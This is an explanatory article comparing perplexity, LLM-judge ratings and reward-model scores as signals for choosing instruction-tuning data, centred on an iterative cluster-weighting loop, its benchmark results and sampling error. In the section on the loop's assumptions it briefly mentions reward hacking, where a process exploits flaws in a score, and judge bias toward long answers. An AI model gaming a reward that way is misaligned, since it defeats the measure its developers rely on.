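# Perplexity, LLM ratings and reward-model scores as signals for selecting instruction-tuning data

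## Choosing instruction data and the three scores

Instruction tuning further trains a pretrained language model, which has learned to continue text, on pairs of an instruction and an answer so that it learns to respond to requests. These pairs are plentiful because language models now write most of them, but many are repetitive, trivial or wrong, so developers have to choose which ones to train on. Developers often score every pair and use the scores to guide this choice. Three scores recur in the research: perplexity, which measures how hard an answer is to predict; a quality rating from a strong language model; and the output of a reward model, which is trained on human or AI preferences.

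### Samples, pools and budgets

A sample is an instruction paired with an answer. In one sample, adapted from a problem in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, the instruction is "Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and splits them evenly between 16 people. How many does each person get?" and the answer is "Six cookies each." The answer stored in the dataset is called the reference answer, to distinguish it from one the model would write.

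During training, the model predicts the reference answer one token at a time (a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark), and the training procedure adjusts the model to make each correct token more probable. In *Lecture 2* of a course on this kind of training, Lambert explains that the loss usually counts only the tokens of the answer. The model therefore learns to answer Beth's question, not to ask it, so a bad answer does more direct damage than a clumsy question.

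The pool is the set of samples one may choose from, and the budget is the number one may train on. In *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) built one pool of 300,000 fairly good samples and another of 100,000 weaker ones, and selected 6,000 from each. In *Diversify and Conquer*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024) selected 10,000 of the 196,000 samples in the WizardLM dataset, about 5%.

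Such a small share can be enough, and sometimes it beats the whole pool. In *T-SHIRT* (Fu, Hamman and Dutta, 2025), models trained on 5% of a dataset beat models trained on all of it by up to 5.48 points, averaged over eight benchmarks. But in *Agentic Instruction Data Selection* (2026), subsets of 10,000 samples beat the full pool in only 12 of 18 single-domain settings.

These budgets are also small compared with current practice. According to Lambert, about 10,000 good human-written samples could produce a leading model soon after ChatGPT appeared, but it now takes around a million prompts. The open dataset for Tülu 3 held about 300 million tokens, and the one for Olmo 3, a reasoning model released about a year later, held about 20 billion. It is unclear whether a method that works at 10,000 samples still helps at a million. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026), which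 studies data selection for one specific target task, found that the methods that did best on average at low budgets lost their advantage as the budget grew.

### The selection problem

Let *D* be the pool, *b* the budget, and *Q*(*S*) the performance of the model after training on a subset *S*. The task is to find

$$S^* = \arg\max_{S \subseteq D,\ |S| = b} Q(S)$$

Testing every possible subset is infeasible. There are more than 10^17,000 ways to choose 10,000 samples from 196,000, and each subset would require a full training run and an evaluation. Liu and colleagues therefore frame the problem as a search for the best selection rule instead of the best subset. They try a handful of rules, train a model on the data each one picks, and compare the resulting models. Most of the evidence in this field comes from comparisons of this kind.

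The usual rule starts from a signal, a number for each sample that takes little compute compared with a training run. A signal describes one sample, so it can't fully replace *Q*, which describes the whole subset. Suppose the pool holds fifty near-copies of Beth's problem, all correct and clearly worded. Every copy deserves a good score on its own, but the fiftieth teaches the model almost nothing after the other forty-nine. Better scoring of individual samples can't fix this, so the rule has to take into account how samples relate to each other.

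The rule can use a score in different ways. A filter keeps only the *b* highest-scoring samples, as Liu and colleagues did when they compared signals, or only those above a threshold. A sampling probability makes high-scoring samples more likely to enter the training set without excluding the others. A group weight averages the scores over a group of similar samples and uses the average to set that group's share of the next batch.

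The way we choose samples matters as much as the score. For example, we might have four samples and a budget of two. Sample A is Beth's problem, D is another arithmetic problem with a wrong answer, and B and C are requests to write a letter.

| Sample | Group | Score | Filter | Chance per draw, by score | Chance per draw, by group weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | arithmetic | 0.9 | keep | 45% | 25% |
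| B | letters | 0.6 | keep | 30% | 25% |
| C | letters | 0.4 | drop | 20% | 25% |
| D | arithmetic | 0.1 | drop | 5% | 25% |

Both groups average 0.5, so each gets half of the draws, and a random pick within a group is as likely to select the wrong answer as the right one. Group weights can shift training towards a better kind of data, but they cannot remove a bad sample from a good group. They are, however, less sensitive to errors in single scores, because those errors partly cancel in the average.

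A top-*b* filter uses only the order of the scores, whereas a sampling probability depends on their size. Adding 1 to every score in the table leaves the filter's choice unchanged, but it lowers A's chance per draw from 45% to 32% and raises D's from 5% to 18%. A signal with no natural zero point therefore needs rescaling before it can serve as a probability, and choosing the rescaling also means choosing how strongly to select.

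### Perplexity

Write *x* for the instruction and *y*₁, …, *y*_T for the *T* tokens of the answer. A language model assigns each token a probability given the instruction and the tokens before it. The perplexity of the answer is the exponential of the average negative log-probability:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

"Six cookies each." has four tokens if the full stop counts as one. If a model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, the negative natural logarithms are 1.609, 0.693, 0.693 and 0.223, which sum to 3.219 and average 0.805. The perplexity is the exponential of that average, 2.24. The model's average uncertainty is the same as if it were choosing each token from 2.24 equally likely options. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 would have the minimum perplexity, which is 1.

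The average in that calculation, 0.805, is also the ordinary training loss on this sample, so computing perplexity takes only one pass of the model over the text, with no generation and no second model. Averaging puts answers of different lengths on one scale, but a short answer has few easy tokens to offset a hard one. For example, if the answer were just "Six", with its probability of 0.2, the perplexity would be 5.

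A sample with high perplexity may be one the model can learn from or one it should never be trained on. If the model gave "Seven" a probability of 0.01 as the first token and the rest stayed the same, the wrong answer "Seven cookies each." would have a perplexity of 4.73. A correct answer to an unfamiliar problem could easily have the same value. Anyone using perplexity to select data therefore has to decide whether to keep samples with high or low values. Liu and colleagues, for instance, computed it with the pretrained model, treated high values as a sign of difficulty and selected the samples with the highest values.

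### LLM judges and reward models

An LLM judge is a strong language model that a developer prompts to grade a single answer or pick the better of two. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) named this practice and studied it systematically. A judge given Beth's problem and the answer "Six cookies each." might score it 7 out of 10 and note that the answer is right but shows no working.

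A reward model is usually a language model with an extra output layer that turns an instruction and an answer into a single score. Developers train it on pairs of answers to give the preferred one the higher score (the Bradley-Terry method). Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a score of 1.3 for "Six cookies each." is uninformative without another answer's score to compare it with.

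Unlike perplexity, both of these are meant to measure quality, and higher is supposed to be better.

### Embeddings and k-means

To deal with the fifty copies of Beth's problem, a selection method needs a measure of similarity, which embeddings can provide. An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, typically hundreds or thousands of them, that can be treated as a point in space. Texts with similar content have points close together. Yu and colleagues embedded each instruction together with its answer, using a commercial model from Cohere. Beth's problem would then be near other short division problems and far from requests for cover letters.

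K-means clustering sorts these points into *k* groups, where the user picks *k*. It looks for centres *c*₁, …, *c*_k that make the total squared distance from each point to its nearest centre as small as possible:

$$\min_{c_1,\dots,c_k} \sum_{x_i \in D} \min_{j} \lVert x_i - c_j \rVert^2$$

Here *x*ᵢ is the embedding of a sample. The standard algorithm starts with rough guesses for the centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the mean of its points. It repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. With the points 1, 2, 9, 10 and 11 and *k* = 2, it ends with centres at 1.5 and 10 and a total squared distance of 2.5.

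An alternative objective, k-center, minimises the largest distance from any point to its nearest centre, instead of the sum of these distances. Outliers therefore have far more influence, and one garbled sample far from everything else can end up with a centre of its own.

Clusters serve as the groups for group weights. A simpler method uses no score and samples from each cluster in proportion to its size. With a budget of 10,000 examples, a cluster that makes up 2% of the pool supplies 200 of them.

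### The benchmarks behind the comparisons

The performance *Q* has to come from somewhere, and five benchmarks appear again and again:

- MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects; the score is the percentage correct, and guessing gives 25%.
- GSM8K, from Cobbe and colleagues, consists of 8,500 grade-school word problems like Beth's that take two to eight steps, about 1,000 of them for testing; only the final answer counts.
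- HumanEval, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), has 164 hand-written programming problems, and unit tests decide whether the model's code works.
- MT-Bench, from Zheng and colleagues, has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories such as writing, reasoning and roleplay; an LLM judge rates the answers from 1 to 10.
- AlpacaEval has 805 instructions; an LLM judge compares the model's answer with one from a fixed baseline model, and the score is the win rate.

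An LLM judge scores MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, while a program can check the answers for the other three benchmarks. If a study selects data with a judge or a reward model and then tests the trained model with a judge, the two may share a bias, such as one toward long answers. The selection can then raise the benchmark score without making the model more useful.

LLM judges' bias toward longer answers is well documented. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked AlpacaEval's baseline model to be concise or detailed. Its win rate against its normal answers was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when detailed. After they fitted a regression to estimate the win rate at equal length, the range narrowed to between 41.9% and 51.6%. Results from before that correction need more caution. MT-Bench scores also depend on the judge model. Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4,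 while *SafeTuneBed* (2025) used the smaller GPT-4o-mini, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

Dropping the judged benchmarks would not solve the problem, because benchmarks with checkable answers miss much of what instruction tuning is meant to improve. Zheng and colleagues found that people strongly preferred tuned chat models to their base models even where their MMLU scores barely differed.

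All five tests are old for this field. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 benchmarks and found that 29 no longer reliably separate the leading models; it names HumanEval as one that saturated quickly. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists several leading models above 90 on MMLU, and newer ones such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported MMLU score. The tests are still usable for data selection because most experiments involve much weaker models. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that Yu and colleagues trained on 10,000 random samples got 42.4% on MMLU and 13.3% on GSM8K, which leaves plenty of room for a better subset to raise the scores. It is much less clear what such a gain would mean for a model that already scores above 90.

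### Selecting once or repeatedly

Static selection computes the scores once, selects all the samples in the budget, and then trains the model. Iterative selection splits the budget across several rounds. After training on the samples from one round, it uses the partly trained model to help compute new scores, then selects the next samples. With a budget of 10,000 samples and three rounds, each round selects about 3,300.

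New scores can differ from the old ones only if the signal depends on the current model. Perplexity under the model in training changes as the model learns, because "Six cookies each." becomes easy to predict once the model can do such divisions. A judge or reward model that looks only at the reference answer should give it the same score however much the model has learned. To be useful in a loop, it must also score the current model's answers. The gap score does this by subtracting the score of the model's own answer from the score of the reference answer to the same instruction. If the model still answers "Eight cookies each.", the gap should be large, and it should close once the model gets the division right.

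## One selection loop run with each of the three signals

In 2024, Yu and colleagues built a selection loop on the gap score and ran it separately with perplexity, GPT-4 ratings and a reward model. They kept the pool, budget and model the same, so the experiment is close to a direct comparison of the three signals.

The loop selected 10,000 samples from WizardLM in three rounds of about 3,333 each. WizardLM contains 196,000 samples, created by using a language model to rewrite simple instructions into more complicated and more varied ones. The starting model was Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, before any instruction tuning.

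### The steps of the loop

Before the first round, Yu and colleagues embedded every sample and sorted the pool into clusters with k-means. Each cluster has a weight, which is its share of the next batch. A round then goes like this:

1. Draw about 3,333 new samples, with the weights deciding how many come from each cluster.
2. Train the model on the samples drawn so far.
3. Give the trained model the same instructions and let it write its own answers.
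4. Score both answers to each instruction and compute the gap.
5. Average the gaps within each cluster.
6. Multiply each cluster's weight by its share of the total gap, and return to step 1.

There are no gaps yet to guide the first draw, so Yu and colleagues used their own static method, kMQ (k-means-quality). It randomly draws a number of samples from each cluster in proportion to the cluster's size, and samples with higher quality scores are more likely to be drawn. The quality scores come from Liu and colleagues' method, which relies on a language model. All three loops, including the one that uses perplexity, therefore start from data that an LLM helped to choose.

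In symbols, let *r* be the scorer, *x*ᵢ an instruction, and *y*ᵢ^ref and *y*ᵢ^gen the reference answer and the model's answer. The gap for one sample is

$$g_i = r(x_i, y_i^{\text{ref}}) - r(x_i, y_i^{\text{gen}})$$

If cluster *j* has *n*ⱼ scored samples, its average gap *s*ⱼ and its weight after round *t* are

$$s_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i \in j} g_i, \qquad w_j^{(t)} = \frac{s_j}{\sum_c s_c}\, w_j^{(t-1)}$$

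A cluster gains weight when the scorer rates its reference answers much higher than the model's own answers. It loses weight when the model's answers score nearly as high or when the reference answers are poor.

The averages cover only samples the loop has already drawn, so scoring takes little compute. According to *LEAD* (2025), which proposes a different loop, traditional iterative methods run the updated model over the whole dataset after each round. Here that would mean scoring 196,000 samples instead of a few thousand.

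Some details remain unclear. The pseudocode gives every cluster the same starting weight, whereas kMQ weights clusters by size. With 512 clusters, a cluster that holds 2% of the pool would supply about 7 of the first 3,333 samples under equal weighting and about 67 under weighting by size. The pseudocode also appears to restart from the original model each round and train it on everything drawn so far, while the text describes continued training.

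### The three scorers

For perplexity, the gap is a log-ratio:

$$g_i = -\log\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(x_i, y_i^{\text{gen}})}{\mathrm{PPL}(x_i, y_i^{\text{ref}})} = \log \mathrm{PPL}(x_i, y_i^{\text{ref}}) - \log \mathrm{PPL}(x_i, y_i^{\text{gen}})$$

The gap is positive when the reference answer is harder for the model to predict than its own answer. In the earlier example, "Six cookies each." had a perplexity of 2.24. If the model's answer "Eight cookies each." has a perplexity of 1.5, the gap is log(2.24 / 1.5), or about 0.40. (This calculation leaves out the instruction's tokens, which Yu and colleagues include.) One would expect a positive gap for almost every example, whether the reference answer is good or bad, because a model tends to write answers that it can easily predict.

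The GPT-4 scorer rates each answer separately. The prompt asks for a short explanation and then a rating from 1 to 10 based on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. If the right answer to Beth's problem gets a 7 and the wrong one a 3, the gap is 4. Elsewhere in the paper, Yu and colleagues give the scale as 1 to 5, but this hardly matters for the weights, because doubling every gap leaves each cluster's share of the total unchanged.

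The third scorer is FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, an off-the-shelf reward model built on Llama 3. If it scores the right answer 1.3 and the wrong one −0.7, the gap is 2.0.

Adding a constant to every gap pulls the clusters' shares closer together, just as it evened out the chances per draw in the previous section. A scorer that produces large gaps everywhere therefore barely changes the weights, even if it ranks the clusters perfectly. So the three loops may differ in how strongly they favor some clusters over others, as well as in how well they choose which to favor. Yu and colleagues do not report the cluster weights each scorer produced, which would have let readers separate these two differences.

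### The weight update in numbers

For example, three clusters, A, B and C, might have equal weights of one third and average gaps of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The formula multiplies each weight by the cluster's share of the total gap, which gives 0.20, 0.10 and 0.033. These add up to a third instead of one, so dividing each by their sum renormalises them to shares of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10.

If the gaps are the same after the second round, another update gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which renormalise to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Three rounds use only two updates, because no draw follows the third round.

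| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Share of round 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Share of round 2 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Share of round 3 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| Samples over all rounds | 5,720 | 2,763 | 1,517 |

The ratio of A's weight to C's goes from 1 to 6 to 36, so a moderate difference in gaps soon becomes an extreme difference in weights. The final training set is still fairly mixed after three rounds, but after ten it would contain almost nothing from C.

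But the gaps should change as the model learns. Suppose A's gap falls to 0.2 after the second round while the other two don't change. The weights become 55%, 41% and 5%. B now has the largest gap, but A still gets the largest share because its weight carries over from the first update.

The formula fails when a cluster's average gap is negative, which happens if the model's answers score higher on average than the references. With averages of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1, the renormalised weights are 0.75, 0.375 and −0.125, and a negative weight can't be used as a share of a batch. A second update with the same gaps hides the problem because the two minus signs cancel. The weights become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, exactly as if cluster C's average had been +0.1.

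The problem gets worse if most averages are negative, because their sum is then negative and the clusters' ranking reverses. Averages of −0.6, −0.3 and 0.1 also produce weights of 0.75, 0.375 and −0.125, so the cluster with the worst reference answers relative to the model's own would get the most new samples.

Yu and colleagues don't discuss this case. They mention normalising the scores, which might include making them all positive, but their equations have no such step. Anyone who reuses their released code should check what it does with negative averages, because the possible fixes differ a lot. In the example with one negative gap, setting that gap to zero gives shares of 67%, 33% and 0%. C's share would then stay at zero, because the update multiplies old weights. Taking the exponential of each average first (a softmax) gives 45%, 33% and 22%.

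Negative averages were probably uncommon in the original experiment because the references came from a much stronger model than Llama 2 7B. Negative averages would be a bigger concern today, when many small models write better answers than those in a 2023 dataset.

### Results on Llama 2

Yu and colleagues tested the trained models on six benchmarks. MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval appeared in the previous section, but here a HumanEval problem counts as solved if any of ten attempts passes. The others are HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short description; ARC, a set of grade-school science questions; and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

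| Selection | Average | HumanEval | GSM8K | MMLU | ARC | TruthfulQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.8 | 28.5 | 13.3 | 42.4 | 53.6 | 44.8 | 79.9 |
| Clusters, random draw within each | 45.2 | 31.2 | 15.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 | 44.8 | 81.0 |
| kMQ, selecting once | 46.2 | 33.0 | 16.2 | 45.9 | 55.3 | 45.5 | 81.2 |
| Loop with perplexity | 45.1 | 30.4 | 15.6 | 43.9 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 79.9 |
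| Loop with GPT-4 | 46.3 | 34.5 | 16.9 | 45.4 | 55.0 | 45.7 | 80.2 |
| Loop with reward model | 46.9 | 34.3 | 18.4 | 46.1 | 56.0 | 46.3 | 80.1 |

The averages in the table are calculated from the six scores in each row. Yu and colleagues print averages of 44.9, 46.1 and 47.0 for the loops, which don't quite match their own rows, though elsewhere they print 46.9 for the reward-model loop. The order of the three signals is the same either way, but the recalculated averages narrow the reward model's lead over GPT-4 from 0.9 points to 0.6 and put the GPT-4 loop just above kMQ instead of just below it.

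The reported 7% improvement over random selection is relative. The reward-model loop scores 3.1 points higher than random selection, which scores 43.8. Most of the gain comes from HumanEval (5.8 points), GSM8K (5.1) and MMLU (3.7), while the HellaSwag score barely changes.

The loops compare less well with methods that select data once than with random selection, which is a weak baseline here. The perplexity loop does no better than clustering the pool and drawing at random within each cluster, which needs no scores. The GPT-4 loop ties with kMQ. Only the reward-model loop beats kMQ, by 0.7 points on average, and it does worse on HellaSwag by 1.1. That lead depends on how many clusters kMQ uses, since a version with 2,048 clusters averaged 47.7, higher than every loop.

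All three loops share their first round, which uses no gap scores. After this round, the model averages 44.0, matching what random selection achieves with three times as much data. After the second round, the GPT-4 and reward-model loops both average 45.2, while the perplexity loop has fallen to 43.3. The reward model's advantage over GPT-4 therefore comes entirely from the last 3,333 samples.

A loop that draws and trains in three rounds but never changes the cluster weights would have been a useful control. Without it, it is unclear how much of the difference between the loops and kMQ comes from the gap scores and how much from the training schedule. If each round restarts from the original model, the loop processes 3,333, then 6,667, then 10,000 samples per epoch, in total twice as many as a single run. If training continues from the last checkpoint instead, the model sees the early samples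 more often than the late ones.

### Which differences are larger than the sampling error

A benchmark has a limited number of questions, and a model would score a little differently on another set of the same kind. For a score *p* (as a fraction) on *n* questions, the standard error is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With the usual test sets and scores typical of this experiment, the errors are as follows:

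| Benchmark | Questions | Typical score | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 44 | 0.4 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 15 | 1.0 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 80 | 0.4 |
| ARC (challenge set) | 1,172 | 55 | 1.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 45 | 1.7 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 32 | 3.6 |

The standard error of the six-benchmark average is the square root of the summed squares, divided by six:

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.4^2 + 1.0^2 + 0.4^2 + 1.5^2 + 1.7^2 + 3.6^2}}{6} \approx 0.7$$

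This is a rough estimate, because the formula assumes that each question is either right or wrong after one attempt. HumanEval contributes about two thirds of the variance. Its 164 problems count as much in the average as MMLU's 14,042 questions, so solving two more problems raises the average by 0.2 points.

Comparing two models involves two such errors. If they were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.0. Because the models answer the same questions, some of the error cancels, and the standard error could plausibly be as low as 0.7. By the usual 95% standard, a difference between two averages therefore has to be roughly 1.5 to 2 points to be convincing.

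The reward-model loop (3.1 points above random), the GPT-4 loop (2.5) and kMQ (2.4) pass, but the perplexity loop (1.3) does not. The reward model's 1.8-point lead over perplexity is borderline, and its leads over kMQ and GPT-4 are well within the noise. Leaving out HumanEval cuts the standard error of the average to about 0.5, but it also cuts the reward model's lead over kMQ to 0.6, so the conclusion doesn't change.

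The experiment gives good evidence that careful selection beat random selection for this model and pool, and some evidence that perplexity was the weakest of the three signals. It can't show whether a reward model is better than GPT-4, or whether either loop is better than selecting once.

This estimate covers only the choice of test questions. Retraining on a different random draw of samples, or on the same samples in a different order, would also change the score, and Yu and colleagues report a single result per method. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) measures this variation separately, using 7B models whose training differed only in the random seed. Scores can also vary because of randomness in how a model generates its answers. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across 20 evaluation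 seeds, and varied most on tests with only 30 or 40 questions. The tests here are larger, so the effect should be smaller, but any added variation increases the difference needed to show that one method is better than another.

### Transfer to Mistral and Llama 3

Yu and colleagues also trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, neither of which ran the loop itself, on samples selected with Llama 2. This tests whether data that suits one model also suits another.

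| Model | Random | kMQ | Loop with reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 43.8 | 46.2 | 46.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 52.3 | 54.5 | 55.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9 | 61.2 | 59.6 |

Mistral gains 3.0 points over random selection, almost as much as Llama 2, with the largest improvements on TruthfulQA (6.3) and GSM8K (6.0). On Llama 3, the loop's data does no better than a random draw. It loses 2.5 points on HumanEval and 1.7 on GSM8K, the two benchmarks that had improved most for Llama 2. It also scores below kMQ on all six benchmarks, by 1.6 points on average.

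The paper suggests that Llama 3, a more advanced model with much longer training, had little to learn from the samples that Llama 2 struggled with. This fits with how the loop works, since the gaps record where Llama 2 fell short of the references, and Llama 3 may have had different weaknesses or none that this pool could fix. kMQ doesn't depend on any model's answers, which may be why its data still improved Llama 3 by 1.3 points, though that gain is too small to be sure of.

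A loop might still help stronger models despite this result, since Llama 3 might have benefited from selection based on gaps in its own answers. A 2026 short paper, *Active Learning for Scalable Data Selection in Instruction Tuning*, reports a somewhat encouraging result. Its iterative method consistently matched or beat random selection on Llama 3 8B with fewer training samples, even though a much smaller model guided the selection. However, matching or beating random selection is a modest result, and the method differs from the one in the 2024 experiment.

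### The closest later test

No one seems to have directly replicated the three-way comparison. The closest experiment is in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (Kessler, Xia and colleagues, December 2025), which also compares a perplexity-like signal, an LLM judge and a reward model inside a loop, and reports averages over three runs.

In their loop, a small "student" model answers a set of seed problems, and they use a signal to select 1,000 of those problems. For each one, a stronger "teacher" model, usually GPT-4o, writes a new problem modelled on it, with a worked answer. The student then trains from a fresh start on all the new samples so far. They tested four pairings of a reasoning dataset with a student of 7 or 8 billion parameters, including GSM8K with a Mistral model and the Game of 24 (a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24) with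 a Qwen model.

The student's loss on its own answers, which is the logarithm of their perplexity, was the best signal overall. The LLM judge helped somewhat less and took far more compute. The reward model was slightly better than the loss on one logic dataset but did worse than random selection on the Game of 24. Random selection needed 33% to 100% more data to match the best method in each setting.

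The two experiments use perplexity in opposite directions, which may explain much of the difference in their results. Kessler and colleagues select problems where the student's own answer has high perplexity, because this suggests that the student is unsure. In Yu and colleagues' gap formula, high perplexity on the model's own answer makes the gap smaller, so the sample is less likely to be selected. Both loops use reward-model scores in the same direction, favouring instructions that the model answers badly. The later result is therefore a reason to doubt that reward models are the best signal in general, but it doesn't show that the perplexity gap is a good one.

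The tasks also differ. Mathematical and logical problems have one right answer, and when the student model's uncertainty is high, its answer is often wrong. WizardLM contains many open-ended requests, such as writing a letter, where uncertainty may only mean that there are many good answers.

### What has to be true for the loop to work

The loop rests on four assumptions, none of which is safe in general. The first is that the scorer gives better answers higher scores. The gains on the six benchmarks are some evidence that this holds for GPT-4 and the reward model. None of the benchmarks uses an LLM judge, so the gains can't come from a preference for long answers shared by the scorer and the test. But a biased scorer can still misdirect the loop. If it favours length, the largest score gaps appear where the reference answers are long and the model's are short, and the weights shift towards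 those cases. Kessler and colleagues attribute the reward model's failure on the Game of 24 to such a preference. Yu and colleagues list reward hacking, in which a process exploits flaws in a score instead of improving what it is meant to measure, as a problem for future work on their loop.

A large gap is also useful only if it reflects something the model can learn. Suppose one cluster contains questions about obscure court cases. The references contain facts that a 7B model didn't learn in pretraining, so the gap stays large and the loop keeps drawing from that cluster, whether or not the extra samples help.

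Yu and colleagues want more samples from clusters "from which the model learns well" and also more from challenging ones. These aims can conflict, and the formula serves the second. Finding out where the model learns well would require comparing gaps between rounds. If cluster A's gap falls from 0.6 to 0.2 while B's stays at 0.6, training has clearly helped with A, yet the next update multiplies B's weight by three times as much as A's. This is the right choice if the model is only learning B slowly, but it wastes samples if the model can't learn B at all. The Game of 24 results show that difficulty alone is a poor guide. The reward model did pick problems on which the student's accuracy was lower than on a random selection, but training on new problems modelled on them still gave worse results.

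The loop also needs the average over a few drawn samples to represent the rest of the cluster. Yu and colleagues do not say how many clusters the loop used, but it was probably 512, because four of the six scores for kMQ are identical to those they list for that number. A typical cluster would then hold about 383 samples, of which the first round draws six or seven. If gaps within a cluster have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of 6.5 of them has a standard error of about 0.2. Two clusters with true averages of 0.6 and 0.3 would then be ranked in the wrong order about one time in seven. Such errors would be common across hundreds of clusters, and they carry over into the next round because the update is multiplicative.

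The kMQ draw also favours samples with high quality scores, so the drawn samples aren't typical of their cluster, and the references the loop has seen are probably better than those it has yet to see. If a cluster has a few excellent samples and many bad ones, the loop could draw the excellent ones first, give the cluster a large weight because of them, and then draw many of the bad ones.

Finally, scores from early in training have to stay valid later. The loop rescores in every round, but each new weight is a multiple of the old one, so the first gaps influence every later draw. These gaps come from a model that has hardly begun to learn. Yu and colleagues train in batches of 64 samples and raise the learning rate gradually over the first 1,000 steps. One pass over 3,333 samples takes only about 52 steps, so if these settings are right, the learning rate reaches about 5% of its intended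 value before the model writes the answers that decide the second draw. Many of the early gaps may arise because an untuned model doesn't yet know how to respond to a request, a weakness that almost any 3,333 samples would soon repair.

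## Perplexity as a signal

Perplexity was probably the weakest of the three signals in Yu and colleagues' loop, but they tested only one way to use it. Researchers select data with at least four perplexity-based measures, which can pick opposite samples from the same pool.

### Four measures

The simplest measure is the perplexity of the reference answer given the instruction, PPL(*y* | *x*). Some researchers select the samples with the highest perplexity, and others select those with the lowest.

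Instruction-following difficulty (IFD), which *From Quantity to Quality* (2023) introduced, compares how hard the answer is to predict with and without the instruction:

$$\mathrm{IFD}(x, y) = \frac{\ell(y \mid x)}{\ell(y)} = \frac{\log \mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x)}{\log \mathrm{PPL}(y)}$$

Here ℓ is the average negative log-probability per token. Some answers are hard to predict whatever the question, for instance because they contain rare names, and the division should cancel this out. An IFD of 0.4 means that the instruction removes 60% of the loss. At 1 or above, the instruction doesn't help predict the answer, so the answer may belong to a different question. The usual rule is to discard those samples and keep the ones with the highest IFD below 1, on the assumption that they are hard but learnable.

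The perplexity gap is the log-perplexity of the reference answer minus that of the model's own answer. Middle-band selection keeps only samples whose perplexity is neither very low nor very high.

The table applies these measures to three invented samples. One has a good answer, one has a garbled answer, and the last one's answer is a famous text that the model has memorised.

| Answer | Perplexity with instruction | Perplexity without | Perplexity of model's own answer | IFD | Gap | Between 3 and 20? |
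|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 8 | 20 | 2 | 0.69 | 1.39 | yes |
| Garbled | 40 | 42 | 2 | 0.99 | 3.00 | no |
| Memorised | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.10 | 0.84 | 0 | no |

The garbled answer has the highest perplexity, the highest IFD and the largest gap, and the memorised one has the lowest perplexity. Only the band selects the good answer, because the limits of 3 and 20 suit this example. In a real pool, someone has to set the limits without knowing which samples are garbled.

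Developers can combine perplexity with IFD. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) first draws a small training set from a middle band of perplexity and briefly trains a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on it. The trained model then scores every sample by IFD. The project discards samples that score 1 or above and keeps the top tenth of the rest, about 1.75 million.

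The formula above defines IFD as a ratio of losses, but *Superfiltering* (2024) describes it as a ratio of perplexities. Both ratios equal 1 when the two losses are equal, yet they can rank samples differently. In the table, the ratio of perplexities is 0.40 for the good answer, 0.95 for the garbled one and 0.98 for the memorised one, whereas the ratio of losses puts the last two in the opposite order. Comparing IFD results therefore requires knowing which version each paper used.

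### Difficulty or noise

High perplexity can mean either that the model still has something to learn from a sample or that the sample is bad. The argument for selecting high-perplexity samples is that training on a sample whose loss is already near zero barely changes the model, so a developer with a small budget should spend it on the samples with the highest perplexity.

Some high-perplexity samples are bad training data because they are wrong or garbled. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025) argue in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* that even a good answer can do harm if it is far from what the pretrained model would expect. Instruction tuning uses much less data than pretraining, so poorly matched answers can distort what the model learned from the larger corpus.

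The perplexity gap doesn't distinguish useful but unexpected answers from garbled ones. In the table, the model's own answer has a perplexity of 2, so the good reference scores ln(8/2) = ln 4, or 1.39, and the garbled one scores ln(40/2) = ln 20, or 3.00. Suppose one cluster holds only good references, another holds only garbled ones, and both start with equal weights. If the gaps stay the same, the garbled cluster gets 68% of the second round and 82% of the third. A scorer that measures quality would shift weight away from the garbled cluster, because it would rate the garbled reference below the model's own answer.

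Real clusters are more mixed. If a tenth of the references in a cluster are garbled, its average gap rises from 1.39 to 1.55, and its share against a clean cluster rises from 50% to 53%. A little noise therefore changes the weights only slightly. Garbled samples distort the weights most when they resemble each other and k-means puts them in the same cluster.

Subtracting the model's own score does correct for how open-ended a request is. A request for a letter has many good answers, so the model's own letter might have a perplexity of 6 and a good reference 24. The gap in log-perplexity is ln 4, the same as for the good answer in the table. Plain perplexity would make the letter look much harder, although it is only more open-ended.

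### Selecting the most surprising samples

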